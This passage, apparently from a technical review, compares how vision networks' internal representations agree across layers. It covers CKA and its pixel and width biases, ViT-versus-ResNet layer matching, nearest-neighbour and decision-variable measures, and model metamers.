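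The relationship between agreement and accuracy has at least two possible explanations. Networks may disagree because they make different errors, or because images such as silhouettes contain too little of what deep features respond to, leaving mostly activity that differs between networks. In either case, a deep-layer score depends on the images as well as the two networks, so a high score on ImageNet doesn't guarantee a high score on other images.

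### Convolutional networks and transformers

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to compare convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with others trained on CIFAR-100, which has more classes and different ones, and found that the early layers were similar but the later layers were not. Networks of different designs also show a similar order of layers. When Kornblith and colleagues compared shallow and deep networks, the deep network's extra layers seemed to fit between those of the shallow one rather than simply follow them. Yamins and Nayebi summarise the general pattern as early layers matching early layers, middle layers matching middle layers, and late layers matching late layers.

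*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared vision transformers (ViTs) and ResNets trained on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million images. The lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT, and the upper half resembled the next third. The ViT's last layers were less similar to all of the ResNet's layers.

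The middle of the ResNet corresponds to a layer about a quarter of the way through the ViT, and the end of the ResNet to a layer a little past halfway. Comparing layers at the same relative depth would therefore understate the agreement between the two models.

Attention explains some of the difference in early layers. Raghu and colleagues grouped the attention heads in a ViT's first block by how far they reach across the image. The farther the heads reached, the less similar they were to early ResNet layers. The researchers suggest that the ViT's last layers differ because they mainly process its class token, which has no equivalent in a ResNet.

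Early and late layers also resembled each other much more within a single ViT than within a ResNet, largely because of skip connections. When Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs without skip connections in one block, the layers before and after that block were not very similar.

Recent studies also mostly find that layers match in order across models but agree imperfectly. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, report that layers at similar positions are the most alike across models but still differ strongly. For example, classifiers discard information about simple image statistics in their final layers, while other models keep it. They also find that representations change more gradually from layer to layer in transformers than in convolutional networks.

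*Norm or Direction?* (2026) compares VMamba, which processes image patches with state-space layers instead of attention, with MambaOut, a similar network without those layers. The similarity between their representations, measured by CKA, was high in early stages and low in the last. VMamba's last stage also differed from its own preceding layers, while MambaOut's representations stayed similar throughout. The divergence in this pair therefore comes from VMamba's unusual final stage and isn't evidence that deep networks diverge in general.

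### How much agreement comes from the pixels?

Networks that receive the same images could agree in their early layers without having learned anything. A layer of random filters roughly preserves which images have similar pixels, so two bright, blurry photographs stay close together in both networks. Kapoor and colleagues found that the earliest convolutional layers already agreed closely before training, because these layers computed nearly linear functions of the input. Training sometimes lowered this agreement slightly.

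Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, measured the problem and proposed a correction. Let $K$ be a layer's table of similarities between images and $K_0$ the same table computed from the pixels. They subtract as much of the pixel table as fits:

$$\tilde K = K - \hat\alpha K_0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \arg\min_\alpha \lVert K - \alpha K_0\rVert_F^2$$

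After a small adjustment that makes the remainder a valid similarity table, CKA is computed as usual. In a first-layer example, two ResNet-18s with heavy random noise added to their weights had a CKA of 0.99. An ImageNet ResNet-18 and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although this pair should have more in common. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair scored 0.72.

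The same study tested whether learned agreement remains at each depth. It compared an ImageNet ResNet-18 with 50 ResNet-18s trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and counted how many of the 50 pairs were significantly more similar than pairs of random networks. Cui and colleagues made the random networks either by adding noise to trained weights or by shuffling them.

| Block | CKA, noise | CKA, shuffled | Corrected CKA, noise | Corrected CKA, shuffled |
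|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the correction, every pair passed in the first four blocks and almost none passed after that. Early agreement is therefore partly learned. The failures in deep blocks are harder to interpret. A pair passes only if the trained networks are more alike than random ones, and random networks can also have similar deep layers, so a failure doesn't mean that the trained networks share nothing. The trained networks had also learned different classes from different photographs.

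CKA has a second bias that has nothing to do with pixels. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the uncorrected score can approach 1 even for independent random data when there are many more features than images. For two sets of independent Gaussian numbers with $p$ features and $n$ images each, the score is approximately

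$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{p}{p+n}$$

With 1,000 features and 100 images, random numbers score about 0.91. In high dimensions, random points are all about equally far apart, so any two tables of their similarities look much the same. Cui and colleagues' first-layer example used only 20 images. With that many images and the 64 channels in a ResNet-18's first layer, random numbers would score at least 0.76. Some of the 0.99 score may therefore come from this bias instead of the pixels.

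The bias also affects comparisons between layers. Deeper layers often have more channels, so it would tend to hide a decline in agreement with depth. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks became more similar to one another as they got wider, with early layers levelling off first. The same bias could explain part of that increase.

### Measures that rise with depth

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for width and for the common practice of reporting the best-matching pair of layers, which also inflates agreement because deeper networks offer more pairs to choose from. After both corrections, most of the evidence that models converge on the same overall arrangement of data disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

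When agreement is measured by shared nearest neighbours, it can even increase with depth. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared pairs of large vision transformers on 1,024 images from Wikipedia. For each image, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. The best score between vision models was 0.538, or about five neighbours in ten, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. It came from a pair of later layers, but not the final ones.

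Like CKNNA, this score ignores the overall arrangement of images, so two models that both group photographs of boats together will share many neighbours even if one places boats closer to cars and the other places them closer to lakes. Deep layers might therefore score highly because both models have learned similar groups, which is also why Mehrer and colleagues' centroids were consistent.

The choice of token may also contribute. Herbst and colleagues compared class tokens, which may contain little information about the image in early layers because, according to Raghu and colleagues, a ViT's skip connections carry the class token through the first half of the network with little change. The choice made a large difference in *MOSAIC* (2026), which uses CKA to match the layers of image encoders for pathology slides. Average similarity rose from 0.626 in early layers to 0.680 in late ones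 with class tokens, but fell slightly, from 0.899 to 0.867, with an average over all tokens.

The choice of token can't be the whole explanation, since Kapoor and colleagues also compared class tokens and found that agreement fell with depth. But their study measured the whole arrangement of images, and its two ViTs had the same architecture and training data. Varying only the token and the measure in the same models would show which of the two reverses the trend.

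### When CKA mostly measures categories

A high CKA between two networks' deep layers can come almost entirely from both networks separating the same categories. *Dogs aren't Cars*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, argues that CKA mostly measures this separation when the images span many categories.

Suppose two networks each represent four dogs and four cars along two axes. On the first axis, both place dogs at $a$ and cars at $-a$. On the second, the first network gives the four dogs the values 1, 1, −1 and −1, while the second gives them 1, −1, 1 and −1. The cars follow the same patterns. The networks agree perfectly about categories, but their arrangements of the individual dogs are uncorrelated. Linear CKA is then

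$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{a^4}{a^4+1}$$

| $a$ | CKA, all eight images | CKA, dogs only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0 |

As training pushes the categories apart, $a$ grows and CKA approaches 1, even though the networks still disagree about every dog.

In *Dogs aren't Cars*, the models with the lowest capacity had the highest CKA. The paper's proposed explanation is that small models have little room for anything beyond the categories. Agreement between architectures broke down when the images showed only dogs. The paper describes this restriction as removing the category signal entirely, which seems too strong for models trained on ImageNet, because many dog breeds are ImageNet classes. Photographs of a single breed would be a stricter test.

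In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) developed a measure that avoids the problem. For two classes, such as cars and planes, they find the direction in each network's activations that best separates them. Each image's position along that direction shows how car-like or plane-like it is in that network's representation. They then correlate these positions between networks separately for each class, so the difference between the classes can't contribute to the correlation.

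They applied it to the penultimate layers of 43 ImageNet models. Agreement was higher within a family of architectures than between families, and the models did not converge on a single solution. On average, two models agreed about as well as the visual areas of two macaques, which had a correlation of 0.57. That is moderate agreement, given that the models learned from the same images and labels.

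Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) point out in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that common similarity measures give conflicting answers on whether deep networks that differ only in their initial weights learn similar representations. The decline in Mehrer and colleagues' networks is easier to trust because it appeared with several distance measures, although its size varied. With Euclidean distance, single images shared 74% of their variance in the last layer instead of 44%.

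### Images that other models can't recognise

All these measures compare networks' responses to images that people chose. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead used each network to generate the images, to find out which differences between images don't change its responses.

A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image $x_0$ in one layer of a network. To make one, the researchers start with random noise and adjust its pixels to minimise

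$$\frac{\lVert f_l(x) - f_l(x_0)\rVert}{\lVert f_l(x_0)\rVert}$$

where $f_l$ gives the activations in layer $l$. Later layers receive the same input for both images, so they match too, and the network gives both the same label. Earlier layers are free to differ. The researchers kept only metamers whose activations matched far better than those of two random photographs and which the network classified like the original.

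Metamers from early layers look much like the original photograph, because the network has discarded little of the image by then. Many from late layers look like noise. When people sorted metamers from ten vision models into 16 categories, their accuracy fell towards chance as the layers got deeper, although each model still recognised its own metamers.

The researchers then showed each model's metamers to the other models. These generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a ResNet-50, whether its training was standard or self-supervised. So a picture that one network treats as equivalent to a photograph of a bear may be unrecognisable to another network that classifies real photographs of bears just as well. Feather and colleagues conclude that each model has learned to be insensitive to some changes that affect other models.

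This is a harsher test of deep layers than a comparison on photographs. The late-layer metamers are far from anything in the training data, and Kapoor and colleagues found that deep layers agree less on unfamiliar images. The test is also easier for early layers, because any competent model will recognise an image that nearly reproduces the original, whether or not the models ignore the same things.

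Training can reduce the mismatch. Other models more easily recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to cause errors. The same was true of metamers from the middle layers of an AlexNet modified to shrink its activation maps with less distortion. Qian and colleagues found that nine adversarially trained models agreed unusually well with one another despite their different architectures, with an average correlation of 0.69. These models agreed less with ordinary ones, however, so they seem to have converged on a different solution.

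### Early and deep layers compared

The table brings together the measures that researchers have applied at more than one depth.

| Measure | Early layers | Deep layers |
|---|---|---|
| Unit matches between seeds (Kapoor and colleagues) | Strongest, with scores of up to 0.72 to 0.80 | Weaker, with scores as low as 0.20 to 0.29 |
| Procrustes alignment between seeds (Kapoor and colleagues) | Strongest, 2.5 times the untrained score on average | Weaker, but 5.9 times the untrained score |
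| Distances between single images (Mehrer and colleagues) | Nearly the same | 44% to 71% shared variance on CIFAR-10 |
| Distances between category centroids (Mehrer and colleagues) | High | Still high, at 88% shared variance |
| CKA corrected for pixels, different training sets (Cui and colleagues) | Above random networks in all pairs | Above random networks in almost no pairs |
| CKA between a ViT and a ResNet (Raghu and colleagues) | High, but at different relative depths | Low for the ViT's last layers |
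| Shared nearest neighbours (Herbst and colleagues) | Lower than the peak | Highest, at 0.538, but not in the final layers |
| Recognition of another model's metamers (Feather and colleagues) | Mostly successful | Mostly unsuccessful for standard models |

The two measures on which deep layers do well, centroids and nearest neighbours, depend heavily on how a network groups images. The semantic dimensions shared by many models also describe groups, such as food or animals, which is why they can recur in layers that otherwise agree poorly. In the 162-model study, average agreement between dimensions also fell with depth, even as the shared dimensions became more semantic.

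These groups may occupy only a small part of a layer. The penultimate layer of Kornblith and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had 64 units, but two training runs shared only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. The remaining dimensions can still distinguish one dog from another, but two networks trained on the same labels may use them to make different distinctions.
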